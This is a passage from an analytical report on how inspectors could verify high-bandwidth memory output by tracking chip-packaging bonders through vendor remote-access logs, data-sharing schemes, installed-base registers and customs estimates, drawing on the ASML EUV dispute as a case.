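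| Route | What starts it | What the vendor gets | Evidence for packaging machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | A schedule | Log files and machine status at regular intervals | Monthly collection from laser dicing machines, by an unstated method (ASMPT) |
| Support session | A fault and the chipmaker's permission | A live view and selected files | Laser dicing machines (ASMPT); remote control on some products (Besi) |
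| Visiting engineer | Installation, a fault or planned maintenance | What the engineer sees and may take away | Maintenance chart for each machine (DISCO) |

### A remote session from request to closure

Suppose a thermocompression bonder at a memory plant starts placing chips slightly off target, the plant's staff cannot find the cause, and the bonder's vendor has a secureWISE connection. This case is hypothetical because PDF Solutions does not say publicly which bonder vendors, if any, use secureWISE.

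The plant has a secureWISE server on site. John Abbeglen, who directs business operations for the service, explains in 3D InCites that this server connects through an encrypted tunnel to a private network with hubs in the main chipmaking regions. The vendor connects separately to the same network. The plant therefore has one gateway for all its suppliers instead of dozens of separate links, and neither company enters the other's systems directly.

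PDF Solutions describes the server's permissions and logs but not each step of a request. Cisco's manuals for a general industrial remote-access product give more detail, so some of the steps below come from them.

The vendor's engineer starts by requesting access to that one bonder. In Cisco's *Request access to a remote session*, the engineer logs in to the service, finds the machine and clicks a button. The request alone doesn't open a connection to the machine. The chipmaker can block access by ignoring the request, and the vendor can withdraw it and send someone to the site instead.

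Next, an administrator at the plant reviews the request, and the chipmaker alone decides whether to approve it. everything RF's *Telit IoT Solutions Allow Remote Access to Equipment*, which dates from secureWISE's previous ownership, says that the fab controls which tools a vendor can reach, and when and how. KLA-Tencor, a maker of inspection machines, offered similar control around 2001, letting its customers decide which KLA-Tencor employees could connect, when, for how long and to what data.

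The engineer then logs in to the secureWISE server, which checks a password and can require a one-time code. The chipmaker can block the account at this step, and the vendor can too, for example when an employee leaves. PDF Solutions maintains the server and lets only subscribers onto its private network, so it could presumably shut out a whole vendor.

Once the engineer has connected, the server limits what he or she can reach. A permission may cover one bonder but not the one beside it, and may allow copying a log but not changing a setting. The server scans every file sent in either direction for viruses. Limiting what appears on a shared screen is harder. An engineer who connects through VNC normally sees whatever the operator sees, which could include the recipe. Some vendors want the recipe. EPP Europe's *Remote diagnostics service reduces costs* describes a service for circuit-board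 assembly machines that gave the vendor both recipe files and error logs. The chipmaker can withdraw a permission during the session or turn off screen sharing on the machine, and the engineer can disconnect.

The server records what the engineer does, including the time of each file transfer. In Cisco's *Monitor sessions*, plant staff can also join the session to watch, and can end it at any moment. Cisco's *Record inline sessions* adds a video that an administrator can replay. PDF Solutions mentions activity logs for secureWISE, but not video.

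The session closes when the engineer logs out, the allotted time expires or the plant ends it. The vendor keeps any files it has copied, even if the chipmaker cuts the link.

At any point after login, the chipmaker can also unplug the bonder or the server, and PDF Solutions could close the tunnel. A government with authority over PDF Solutions might be able to order the company to do so, although there is no public example. The service is neutral between chipmakers and their suppliers, but a Chinese chipmaker might not see an American company as neutral in a dispute between governments.

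The hub's log might interest a monitor even without process data, because it would record which machine a vendor had connected to, at which plant and on what date. Customers would probably have to agree to the log's release.

### Logs that only the vendor can read

Vendors may also receive data that the chipmaker cannot see. The strongest claim of this kind is in *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), and it concerns only lithography. The essay says that the immersion scanners the Dutch company ASML has running in China, an estimated 350, produce machine data that the fabs using them cannot see, and that ASML uses this data to develop its machines. The claim rests on the word of one pseudonymous author, who reports 30 years of work in lithography. The essay also argues against a proposed American ban on servicing the scanners, partly because the ban might expose this data to Chinese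 toolmakers.

Such logs would count as nonshareable, the term in SEMI E190 for the private part of a machine's data. Park and colleagues explain that this part also includes information shown only on the machine's screen or instrument panel. Nonshareable data is therefore not always secret. An operator or an inspector standing at a bonder might be able to read a counter on its display that no factory computer can collect.

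Even shareable data can become unreadable after a software upgrade. Wang, Liu and colleagues, in *Equipment Data is Valuable Only When it is Accessible*, warn that an upgrade can change the structure or meaning of a machine's data without notice to the user. They describe SEMI E196, a 2025 guide that advises vendors to supply an inventory of the shareable data and to tell users when its structure changes. A monitor would need the same inventory and notices, because otherwise a routine update could look like tampering.

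Bonders and grinders could plausibly keep logs that only the vendor can read, but no such logs are documented. The closest example is ASMPT's monthly collection of data from its laser dicing machines. The data goes to ASMPT's designers, but ASMPT does not say whether the customer can read the files. The public service descriptions of Besi and DISCO do not mention a hidden log.

If such logs exist, a monitor could use the vendor's copy to check the factory's own records, because a chipmaker would find it difficult to convincingly alter a file it can't read. The chipmaker could still delete the file, replace the disk or refuse to let the file leave the factory. It would have good reason to refuse, since it can't check whether an unreadable file contains its recipes.

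### Why chipmakers refuse

Recipes are the most familiar concern. SEMI's *Securing Fab Data* (2026), a summary of a talk by the New York research organisation NY CREATES, lists process recipes and equipment telemetry among the data that a fab needs to protect. A bonder vendor may serve several competing memory makers, and its engineers could carry lessons from one to another without stealing anything.

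A manager at Lam Research, which makes etching machines, told Burggraaf that a vendor can give only limited advice from tool data alone. Maps of defects and yield could help the vendor find the fault faster, but they are among the data that a chipmaker least wants to share.

Production volumes are also sensitive. CIOL reports that the security framework of the International SEMATECH Manufacturing Initiative (ISMI), an industry alliance, lists run rates alongside recipes as information to protect. So few companies make or buy HBM that its volumes would be unusually revealing. If a vendor saw fifty bonders at one memory maker go from half use to full use, it could infer that output had roughly doubled, well before the company published its results. If it also knew the number of layers per stack, it might guess which customer's accelerator the memory was for. This is an inference from the structure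 of the market, but the sensitivity would apply to the figures a monitor wants most.

A vendor's account can also let an attacker in. The NY CREATES speakers said that vendors often have more privileges than they need, and that fabs can see little of what vendors do with them. In SEMI's *Breaking Point* (2026), a summary of the wider discussion at the same conference, SEMICON West 2025, participants reported that compromised vendor accounts had opened a back door into fab systems and that remote maintenance channels had exposed machine controls. The closest evidence from packaging vendors is about ASMPT's circuit-board assembly business. The company's *SMT topics in focus* lists data security and hackers as customers' top concerns about remote connections.

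Cutting the remote link doesn't remove the risk of infection. In 2018, a virus spread through TSMC's fabs in Taiwan after a mistake in installing software for a new tool. The infection began inside the factory, when staff connected the tool to the network.

Some chipmakers object to any change to their machines. Under a policy called "copy exact", a factory keeps its machines identical once a process works, and new diagnostic software could break that match. These chipmakers would object for the same reason to an agreement that required extra reporting software on every bonder, even if no data left the building.

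Chinese law adds its own restrictions. The Data Security Law of 2021 created a category of "important data", which companies can send abroad only after passing a government security assessment. Rules from March 2024 exempt data generated in cross-border manufacturing from the assessment if it contains no personal information or important data. They also let companies treat data as ordinary unless the authorities have notified them or publicly announced that it is important. Under those rules, a Chinese packaging plant could probably send a bonder's alarm log to a vendor in the Netherlands without an assessment. This is less certain for recipes or output figures from a strategically important memory line, because the authorities could classify them as important.

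Article 36 of the same law matters more for a monitor. It forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without government approval. It's unclear whether an international inspectorate would count as such a body. An agreement that China joined could include the approval in advance. Without such a clause, a vendor's Chinese customer could cite the law to refuse to share data, and the government under suspicion would decide whether to approve the transfer.

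### How the argument developed

The industry has argued about vendors' remote access to tools since at least 2000. That April, an executive forum at International SEMATECH, a research consortium of chipmakers, called for a programme of "e-diagnostics", in which a vendor's staff would monitor, diagnose and even control a machine from outside the factory. The forum wanted to halve the cost of field support. According to Burggraaf, downtime can cost a chipmaker up to $100,000 per hour for a single tool. KLA-Tencor was already resolving 25 per cent of service calls online, but it needed six to nine months of audits to qualify its system with each new customer.

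The consortium's guidelines set out four levels of ability, which *e-diagnostics Technology for Supporting e-manufacturing* (Sako, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2003) lists as remote access, remote operation with data collection, automated analysis, and prediction of faults. The paper also describes a working system for Hitachi's etching machines. A controller beside the machine stored 2,500 data items every half second, or about 432 million readings a day, and passed on in real time only what remote monitoring required. To investigate a fault, an engineer could log in, share the machine's screen and download stored files. No comparable system for a bonder has been described publicly, but the arrangement would suit one, because a monitor could receive a small regular report while the full record stayed in the plant.

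Chipmakers were slow to adopt any of this. Around 2006, Vallurupalli wrote in *Remote Diagnostics Offer Benefits Without IP Loss* that not much had materialised because customers would not let vendors through their firewalls. His company sold an alternative, software with which machines diagnose themselves, so he had a commercial interest in this view. ISMI tried to make sharing safer with a framework that, according to CIOL, called for confidentiality agreements and for access controls built into the machine's software. Chipmakers and vendors would each identify the information they wanted to protect.

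The ISMI framework also required owners to purge all such information from a machine at the end of its life. That makes commercial sense, but if a plant wiped a retired bonder's logs, a monitor would lose the machine's own record of past production. An agreement would need to require a sealed copy of the logs before the purge.

After the virus at TSMC, attention moved from confidentiality to the security of the machine itself. *Industry Pushes For Fab Tool Security Standards* (LaPedus, 2020) describes two draft standards, one led by TSMC and a Taiwanese research institute, the other by Intel and the software company Cimetrix. Securing the tools was a large task, since a big chipmaker might have 1,500 tools from 75 vendors, with as many as eight computers in one tool, according to a TSMC estimate cited by LaPedus. Meanwhile, the pandemic was making remote support more attractive. SEMI reported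 that chipmakers' use of remote-diagnosis software more than doubled between February and April 2020.

Both drafts became standards in 2022. SEMI says E187 sets basic requirements for a machine's operating system, network security, malware protection and security monitoring. E188 covers the ways malware can enter during delivery and support, including networks, removable media and replacement disks. Both are voluntary, and neither determines whether a vendor may connect.

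A third standard, E191, published in 2024, might incidentally help a monitor. It defines a report to the factory that identifies each vendor-supplied computer connected to the factory's network and lists its operating system and version. A complete set of these reports would be a partial inventory of the plant's machines, which an inspector could compare with the declared list of bonders. Any machine that its owner had kept off the network would be missing.

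Recent publications have not settled the old dispute over vendor access. NY CREATES urged fabs to treat it as a security risk that needs continuous oversight. Rajendiran (2026), in *Operationalizing Secure Semiconductor Collaboration*, a defence of secureWISE that PDF Solutions also publishes, argues that isolation has become a risk too. Modern security depends on frequent updates, and Rajendiran points out that isolated fabs must test every change extensively, which leaves known weaknesses open for a long time. Both sides can cite old machines as evidence, because a computer with an outdated operating system needs patches, which are easier to deliver over a link, but is also the kind its owner would least want to connect.

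### How many factories allow a connection

No reliable figure has been found in public sources. Most of the available numbers come from the successive owners of secureWISE, who had a commercial interest in promoting the service.

ILS Technology (2013) said that secureWISE was in over 90 per cent of the world's 300-millimetre fabs. PDF Solutions (2025) still gave the share as "over 90%" when it announced that it would buy the service for $130 million, and reported more than 190 fabs and 100 equipment vendors. PDF Solutions' *Addressing Semiconductor Cybersecurity Challenges through Robust Industry Standards and Globally Secure Frameworks* puts the number of fabs at over 300, while its *secureWISE Data Sheet* mentions only "over 50" vendors. The figures may come from different years or measure different things, and the company does not explain how it counts.

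PDF Solutions' *Secure Remote Connectivity in Semiconductor* says that the industry has treated secure remote access as impossible for over two decades. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that nine out of ten leading fabs have had the company's remote-access server since at least 2013.

The statements are compatible if most fabs have the server but connect only some of their machines. PDF Solutions gives a total of "tens of thousands of tools" in its 300 fabs, which would average 100 to 300 tools per fab if the total is between 30,000 and 90,000. A large chipmaker may have 1,500. The comparison is rough because many fabs are smaller, but it suggests that a server in the building is weak evidence that any particular machine is online. The percentages also refer to 300-millimetre fabs, which may not include the buildings where memory makers stack their chips.

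Other figures are no better suited to the question. Vallurupalli cites an unnamed survey in which about a third of machine makers used remote diagnostics, but the survey is about twenty years old and covered machine makers of all kinds. LaPedus's account of SEMI's doubling in 2020 gives no starting point.

Semiconductor Digest describes a programme at the chipmaker LSI Logic under which suppliers had to apply for remote access and justify it. ILS Technology said that many fab owners let vendors connect to fab machines only through secureWISE. Neither example shows how a memory maker handles remote access to its bonders today. To find out, a negotiator would have to ask the three HBM producers and their vendors about each machine.

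### What could leave the factory and still help a monitor

Chipmakers and their suppliers have developed several ways for chipmakers to get help without sharing all their data. They designed these methods for repairs and improving yield, so a method that works well for a vendor may be useless to a monitor.

Local analysis keeps the data in the plant. In Vallurupalli's version, the machine detects its own fault and sends out a request naming the part to replace, such as a bonder's heater. From that request, a monitor would learn that the machine exists and that someone is trying to keep it working, but not how many chips it has placed.

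The same method would be more useful for counting stacks of eight or more layers. A program beside the bonder could count them and send out only the daily total, though no vendor is known to offer this. Someone both sides trust would have to check that the program counted correctly and received real data, which is a problem of authentication rather than privacy.

Filtered exports release only selected data. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Secure Data Sharing Becoming Critical For Chip Manufacturing*, Eli Roth of Teradyne, a maker of test equipment, says chipmakers guard data about the chips themselves most closely, then data about the process, and probably protect data about equipment health the least. This order suits a monitor fairly well, because the running time it needs is closer to equipment health than to a process recipe.

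Whether the data is useful to a monitor depends largely on what the filter removes. Roth has seen process data turned into a "health score", which might fall from 95 per cent as a machine approaches maintenance. A bonder could keep a perfect score whether it made enough memory for 200 accelerators a day or made none at all. If the filter anonymises the data by removing the serial number to protect the factory, nobody can match the readings to a declared machine.

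A pilot at IBM's Vermont plant around 2001 sent out data closer to what a monitor could use. According to Burggraaf, a local hub sent only alerts and a record of each tool's state under the SEMI E10 standard, which divides a machine's time into categories such as productive, on standby and down for repair. The pilot covered etching and sputtering tools, not bonders, but the categories apply to any production machine.

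Productive time would be a useful check on declared output, but with one large ambiguity, because a bonder's speed can vary. Suppose a plant declares that a bonder stacked the memory for 100 accelerators in a day, which takes 9,600 placements under the earlier assumptions. At 1,000 placements an hour, the work takes 9.6 hours. If the state record shows 19.2 productive hours, the plant may have made twice what it declared, or the bonder may have run at 500 placements an hour. Including a placement count in the export would distinguish the two cases without revealing the recipe.

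Zero-trust sharing controls which data each user can see, rather than giving everyone the same filtered set. The system checks every user and request, even from inside the factory's own network, and grants only the access a task requires. Semiconductor Engineering's *Zero-Trust Data Sharing Architectures Redefining Chip Manufacturing* quotes the head of the data company Athinia, who says partners can use data without seeing it and can verify who had access and when. A chipmaker could use such a system to let a monitor read only the hourly counts for named bonders. The access log would show whether anyone later withdrew that permission.

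The same article describes practical limits to zero trust. Aftkhar Aslam, who runs the analytics company yieldWerx, calls converting an existing factory a "mammoth undertaking". He considers wafer fabs the most advanced users, with packaging still catching up. Howard Read of PDF Solutions says there is no international standard for auditing a zero-trust system, so a monitor couldn't rely on a certificate. The chipmaker also normally sets the rules. In Teradyne's version, the customer provides the encryption keys and nobody else has them, including Teradyne.

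| What leaves the plant | What a monitor could learn |
|---|---|
| Request for a replacement part | The machine exists and its owner wants it repaired |
| Health score | Almost nothing about production |
| Machine states with serial number | When the machine was working, but not how fast |
| Hourly placements with serial number | An upper limit on undeclared stacking by that machine |
| Daily count of tall stacks with serial number | Probable HBM output |

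The counts in the last two rows would be the most useful to a monitor, and a local program or a narrow zero-trust permission could supply them. Sharing only these counts would protect recipes but still reveal production volumes, which chipmakers also want to hide. Without the volumes, the data would lose most of its value to a monitor.

A chipmaker could avoid this by giving the counts to the monitor but not to the vendor. The monitor doesn't sell bonders to the chipmaker's rivals, although a government with a seat on the inspectorate may have its own memory industry to favour. Another option comes from early e-diagnostics work, in which AvantCom, the company behind the IBM pilot, designed a third-party store where two companies could deposit data and use each other's under agreed rules. A chipmaker could deposit its declared output and its bonder counts in such a store, and the monitor would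 receive only an alert when the two differed by more than, say, 5 per cent. Inspectors could then ask for the underlying records for the machine and day in question.

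## Vendors' records of where each machine is

A vendor knows which machines it has sold, even if their owners never let it connect to them or later cut off telemetry. Its record of the installed base, meaning all the machines in its customers' hands, starts as a list of sales and grows with every service visit and parts order. But the record only shows where a machine was when someone last had a reason to update it, which for a bonder could be years ago.

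### What the record holds and why vendors keep it

A vendor's entry for a bonder would normally begin with its serial number, model, buyer, delivery address and installation date. The vendor would add its configuration (bonding heads, software version, paid options) and warranty dates, then a history of repairs and parts.

| Field | What a monitor could learn | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | Which machine this is | Someone can swap the plate or the computer that stores the number |
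| Configuration | Whether the machine could stack memory | The owner may have changed it since |
| Delivery address | Where to look first | The machine may have moved |
| Warranty dates | When the vendor will probably lose regular contact | An expired warranty says nothing about whether the machine still runs |
| Service visits | That an engineer saw the machine on a given day | It may have left the next day |
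| Parts orders | That someone is keeping a machine of this model alive | The part may be for a different machine |

This list is inferred from how equipment makers do business, and packaging vendors disclose only pieces of it, such as DISCO's maintenance chart for each machine. ASMPT must also have a list of the laser dicing machines from which it collects monthly data. It has announced orders for nineteen thermocompression bonders, but outsiders can't tell from the announcements where those machines are now.

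The commercial motive for keeping such records is best documented at the scanner maker ASML. According to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, servicing and upgrading machines already sold brought ASML €2.8 billion of its €9.3 billion revenue in the second quarter of 2026, about 30 per cent. ASML needs to know where its machines are to sell upgrades for them and to decide where to keep parts and engineers. TMTPost (2023) reported that ASML had 12 warehousing and logistics centres, a repair centre and more than 1,600 employees in China.

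Export controls also give vendors a legal reason to record where each machine is. Peter Wennink, ASML's former chief executive, has said that the company can service most of its machines in China, but not with controlled spare parts of American origin. ASML therefore needs to know which machine a part is for, and whose factory that machine is in, before it ships the part. Packaging vendors have similar reasons to keep records, though probably weaker ones, because their machines depend less on constant service.

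### How an entry goes out of date

Suppose a vendor delivers a thermocompression bonder to a packaging contractor. Each step in this hypothetical history is ordinary for a factory machine.

In the third year, the contractor moves the bonder to another of its plants. The vendor updates the address if the contractor asks it to reinstall and calibrate the machine, but doesn't learn of the move if the contractor's own technicians do the work. An export licence may not reveal the move either, because the machine never crosses a border.

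In the sixth year, the contractor sells the bonder to a broker, who stores it and then sells it to a refurbisher. The vendor's file still lists the contractor. The refurbisher replaces the control computer and two worn bonding heads, then sells the machine to a company the vendor has never dealt with. The software may now report a different serial number from the one on the frame, or none.

The new owner's first parts order is the vendor's best chance to notice that a machine has been resold. An unfamiliar company that quotes an old serial number either has bought the machine or is buying for someone who has. A careful buyer would avoid notice by ordering through the previous owner or a broker, or by buying a second old bonder and stripping it for parts. The owner can then truthfully report the stripped machine as scrapped, although its heads and cameras are in use in another bonder.

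Unreported moves add up if nobody corrects the vendor's file. If 5 per cent of machines move each year without the vendor's knowledge, 77 per cent of the addresses (0.95 to the fifth power) are still right after five years, and 60 per cent after ten. At 1 per cent a year, the figures would be 95 and 90 per cent. These rates are assumptions, and the true one probably differs a great deal between a memory maker that runs its bonders in one large plant and a contractor that buys and sells used machines.

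A vendor's record can also become wrong when the machine hasn't moved. Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* describes rules that allow ASML to maintain its more capable scanners in China but not to improve their performance beyond narrow limits. If a fab gets an upgrade from somebody else, ASML's record understates the machine's performance. A bonder's record could become wrong in the same way, since ASMPT says that users can reconfigure its FIREBIRD model in the field.

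A correct address also doesn't show what a machine is used for. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-a-Mole* describes two fabs of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC joined by an overhead track that can carry wafers between them. The United States restricts sales to one of the buildings, while the other may import equipment for older kinds of chip. SemiAnalysis clearly suspects that wafers move between the two, but its only evidence is that the track exists. A bonder delivered to the unrestricted building at such a site could be used for the restricted building's production without leaving the location in the vendor's records.

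Some machines have never been put to work. 自由時報's *中國國產DUV還沒問世！兩大廠商驚曝囤積ASML曝光機三年用量* (2026), from a Taiwanese newspaper, relays a *Financial Times* report that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC had bought enough scanners for three years of expansion. A machine in a crate needs no repairs or parts, so in a vendor's records it would look the same as a machine whose new owner was avoiding contact.

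### The dispute over an EUV machine

In June 2026, American officials raised the possibility that ASML had lost track of one of the largest machines in the industry. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes the dispute, which Bloomberg first reported. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told senior ASML executives in a series of meetings that Washington believed an EUV lithography machine could be operating in China. Only ASML makes these machines, and it has been unable to sell them to China since 2019.

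ASML replied that it "has never shipped an EUV machine to China", nor any part specially designed for one. It said the machines are about the size of a school bus, weigh about 180 tonnes, exist in small numbers and need constant servicing. ASML thought it nearly impossible for anyone to move one, let alone run it, without its knowledge. The Dutch foreign ministry did not address the specific accusation in the reply quoted by trend.at's *ASML weist US-Bedenken über Chip-Anlage für China zurück* (2026). It said that all equipment, components and technology covered by the export rules need a licence, and that it enforces this strictly.

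Lutnick's department did not answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had proof. Other senior officials, speaking anonymously, said they had indications that ASML was not acting in good faith and pointed to exports of EUV-related equipment, which ASML denies. The officials declined to give evidence because it was too sensitive. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) reports that some industry observers were sceptical and even mocking, since the machines travel in huge cargo planes and need extensive installation and calibration. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) says there was still no public evidence by late July.

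ASML's statement covers only its own shipments, so it doesn't rule out that a customer elsewhere passed a machine on. The argument from size and servicing against such a transfer is convincing for a whole working machine, but less so for parts. Gilli and colleagues treat a complete scanner, a major subsystem and loose components as separate possibilities, and they mention reports that former ASML engineers helped a Chinese laboratory build a prototype by taking apart older machines. A vendor that knows where all its complete machines are may know much less about what happened to the parts of retired ones.

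Gore-Langton repeats Bloomberg's remark that the affair left ASML to prove a negative. ASML could do so by showing an outside inspector a complete list of the EUV machines it has built, by serial number, with recent proof of where each one is. If every machine were accounted for elsewhere, no complete machine could be in China. The accounts of ASML's reply mention no such list. Publishing one would reveal its customers' business, but an inspectorate could examine it in confidence.

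Having the vendor's whole register would also help a monitor check secret evidence. The American officials would not show ASML their evidence, so ASML could not answer it. A monitor with an intelligence tip about one bonder would face the same difficulty, because asking the vendor about that bonder would reveal the tip. If the monitor already had the register, it could look up the machine without telling anyone which one.

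### Why the same defence is weaker for a bonder

ASML's defence depends mostly on the physical nature of its product, and a bonder is a very different object.

| Part of the defence | EUV machine | Thermocompression bonder |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About a school bus, 180 tonnes (Gore-Langton) | 1.6 by 1.2 metres of floor (Besi) |
| Transport | Huge cargo planes (Liu) | A lorry, inferred from its size |
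| Number of makers | One | Several, in at least three countries |
| Number of machines | Small | ASMPT alone announced orders for nineteen at once |
| Service | Constant | Besi advertises more than 95 per cent uptime; dependence on the vendor is unclear |

A bonder can be moved without a cargo plane, and several would fit in one shipping container. A monitor would also have to combine the registers of at least half a dozen bonder vendors that answer to different governments, whereas ASML can account for every EUV machine from its own files.

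The argument from servicing partly applies here. Even at 95 per cent uptime, a bonder meant to run around the clock is down for about eight hours a week, so somebody has to maintain it. It is much less certain that this has to be the vendor's engineer. An owner with ten bonders and two more to strip for parts might manage for years without ordering any. Owners of hybrid bonders could depend more on the vendor because the process is newer, but that is a guess.

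Price affects how closely vendors and fabs watch a machine. TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade* puts an EUV machine at over $200 million and an immersion scanner, which prints through a layer of water and is a step less advanced, at close to $90 million. At such prices a fab wants the maker's support and the maker has good reason to track each unit, but both motives weaken as the price falls. To judge how far they weaken for bonders, a negotiator would need each vendor's prices, annual shipments and share of machines under a service contract. Without these figures, it would be unwise to believe a bonder vendor that said, as ASML did, that it would surely have noticed.

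### What outsiders can reconstruct

Governments and researchers have tried to count chipmaking machines without vendors' records. The most detailed recent attempt, by the Centre for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), covers immersion scanners in China. *Kína több száz ASML-rendszert vásárolt az elmúlt években* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026) dates the analysis to September 2026. *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026) spread the CTS count in October.

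CTS estimates that Chinese-owned companies imported a total of about 343 machines between 2012 and 2026, according to Banasiak (2026) in *Liczby nie kłamią. Chiny zrobiły zapasy przed sankcjami*. The estimate excludes foreign companies' plants in China, and CTS does not claim that all 343 machines are running. About 270 are NXT:1980i machines, about 22 are the newer NXT:2050i, six are another advanced model and 45 are older machines.

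WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026) says that Chinese chipmakers had 343 machines at the start of 2026, which presents an estimate of imports as a count of machines in place. It lists the six advanced machines as NXT:2000i, while Banasiak lists them as NXT:2100i. It also gives 296 as the total of the three more capable models, although its own figures add up to 298. These discrepancies hardly matter for a debate about export policy, but two missing scanners or a wrong model number would matter in a register that inspectors use to look for individual machines.

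Neither article explains how CTS made its estimate, but other public figures suggest a possible method. ASML delivered 129 immersion scanners worldwide in 2024. According to Taipei Times (2025), a report to the US Congress found that 70 per cent of ASML's immersion scanners went to China that year, up from 26 per cent in 2022. Seventy per cent of 129 is about 90, which matches CTS's estimate that Chinese companies bought about 90 NXT:1980i scanners in 2024. The match may make the estimate look more reliable than it is, because the congressional figure covers all immersion models and possibly foreign-owned plants too. CTS may also have used the same 70 per cent, in which case the match isn't independent confirmation. WinFuture cautions that nobody can check the CTS figures against ASML's published accounts.

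*Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, separated toolmakers' Chinese revenue by type of customer and found that most of it in 2024 came from state-owned companies. Published accounts don't usually allow such a breakdown, which probably requires the toolmakers' own sales data. A monitor with a legal right to those data could presumably break sales down further, to individual machines.

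Customs records are another source. Tom's Hardware's *China's chipmaking tool purchases skyrocket* cites Chinese data showing imports of 32 lithography systems from the Netherlands in January and February 2024. This count includes both cheap and expensive models, so analysts use the average price to guess which models arrived. DIGITIMES reports that the average price of Dutch chipmaking equipment rose from about $14 million in 2022 to nearly $30 million in 2023, and takes this as a sign of more advanced scanners.

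The inference is reasonable, but the average price can also rise because a country imports fewer simple machines. Suppose a country imports two advanced machines at $60 million each and eight simpler ones at $5 million each, for an average of $16 million. If it starts making simpler machines at home and imports only three of the simpler ones the next year, the average rises to $27 million, even though it still imports two advanced machines. DIGITIMES itself says that local suppliers may have met some of the demand for simpler equipment.

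It is even harder to estimate the number of machines from revenue. In the third quarter of 2023, Chinese customers accounted for 46 per cent of ASML's system sales, but Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* notes that these purchases included measuring equipment as well as scanners. Research firms therefore combine sources. TechInsights' *Scanner & Stepper shipments growth continues into 2026* (2026) draws on financial reports, company statements, feedback from suppliers and its own analysis.

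Where the estimates overlap, they agree on the order of magnitude. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), refers to several hundred DUV machines in China, a class that includes immersion scanners. A pseudonymous lithography engineer has put the number of running immersion scanners at 350. AEI and CTS both want tighter controls on these exports, so a large figure helps their argument, but neither would gain much by inventing one that ASML could easily refute.

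The same methods would give a less accurate count of bonders. Scanners are easier to estimate because a single dominant seller reports worldwide deliveries by type and ships from one country. Bonders come from several vendors in several countries, and the same model may stack memory in one factory and attach logic chips in another. An outside estimate could still be a rough check on vendors' registers. If the vendors declared 400 bonders and customs data suggested 600, the difference would have to be explained.

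### A DISCO saw in Russia

Ukraine's military intelligence service runs an open database of foreign equipment that it says Russian weapons makers use. At least one entry names a packaging machine, an automatic dicing saw from DISCO, according to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit that follows companies' conduct.

The one-line summary gives no model, serial number, factory or delivery date. If the entry is correct, a dicing saw reached a Russian weapons maker and was used there. DISCO may have sold it directly and lawfully long before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, or a broker may have bought it second-hand in a third country. DISCO's records might show exactly where the saw is, or might still place it with a customer who sold it years ago. The entry has no bearing on AI chips, since factories that make many other electronic parts also need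 dicing saws.

The list itself warrants some caution because Ukraine is at war with Russia and wants to put pressure on the suppliers. The summary also attributes one measuring arm, the Absolute Arm 8525-7, and one metal-deposition machine to two different companies each. At least some of these attributions look like copying errors, so a one-line entry is better treated as a lead than as a finding.

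A vendor that has only a product name to go on may say little, as other companies' replies show. ABB, a Swiss-Swedish engineering company, answered that it had stopped taking Russian orders in February 2022 and had opened an internal review. Atlas Copco, a Swedish maker of industrial equipment, said that it had accepted no new Russian orders for capital goods since 5 March 2022 and had completed existing contracts after checking the customer and the goods. Neither company said where any particular machine was.

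With a photograph of the saw's serial-number plate, DISCO could look up the first buyer, the delivery date and the last service visit, and investigators could start by asking that buyer where the saw went. A monitor who found an undeclared bonder could use its serial number in the same way, which is a good reason to require legible serial numbers on the frame and on the main replaceable parts.

### From missing machines to missing accelerators

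Suppose several vendors have shipped 400 bonders that could stack HBM, and an agreement requires each one to be confirmed once a year. To confirm a machine, an inspector or a vendor's engineer must read its serial number on the machine itself at its declared address. A parts order would not count. After a year, the register lists 368 machines (92 per cent) as confirmed, leaving 32 unaccounted for. These numbers are assumptions.

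At the rate worked out earlier, one bonder can stack the memory for 200 accelerators a day. The 32 bonders could therefore stack enough for 6,400 accelerators a day, or 2.3 million a year, and about 234,000 a year at a tenth of that rate. These are upper limits, since a hidden factory would probably run out of wafers first.

Most of the 32 bonders probably have innocent explanations, but the list is a much better place to search than the whole fleet. If two of the 400 bonders are in a hidden factory, a bonder chosen at random from the fleet has a 0.5 per cent chance of being one of them. If both are on the list, a bonder chosen at random from the list has a 6.25 per cent chance, which is 12.5 times higher.

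Inspectors would start with the last known address, because many machines will only have gone a year without a repair or will still be in a crate. They would then search the owner's other plants. If a machine had been sold, they would follow invoices and customs papers from broker to broker until they could see the machine itself. The last group is bonders that owners say they have scrapped.

| Check | Machines resolved | Still missing | Ceiling, accelerators a day |
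|---|---|---|---|
| After the first year | – | 32 | 6,400 |
| Visit the last known address | 14 | 18 | 3,600 |
| Search the owner's other plants | 6 | 12 | 2,400 |
| Follow resales to the present owner | 5 | 7 | 1,400 |
| Examine the remains of scrapped machines | 4 | 3 | 600 |

The results in the table are invented, but the order is realistic, with the easy checks first and the doubtful ones last. Claims that a machine was scrapped deserve the most suspicion, because they would be convenient for a cheat. A photograph of an empty frame proves little, since the bonding heads, cameras and control computer could have been moved elsewhere. Inspectors would want to see those parts or a record of their destruction.

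Three missing bonders, less than 1 per cent of the fleet, could still stack the memory for 219,000 accelerators a year at the same rate, or about 22,000 at a tenth of that rate. The vendors could flag the three serial numbers and report any request for parts, software or repairs. If no request comes, the machines may no longer work, or their owner may not need the vendors' help.

The 368 confirmed machines also need checking, because someone could bribe an engineer or copy a plate. If five of the confirmations are false, inspectors who visit 50 of the 368 machines at random have a 52 per cent chance of catching at least one. With 150 visits, the chance rises to 93 per cent. Inspectors could check many machines on one trip, because HBM production is concentrated in few plants and an inspector in one of them might check dozens of bonders in a day.

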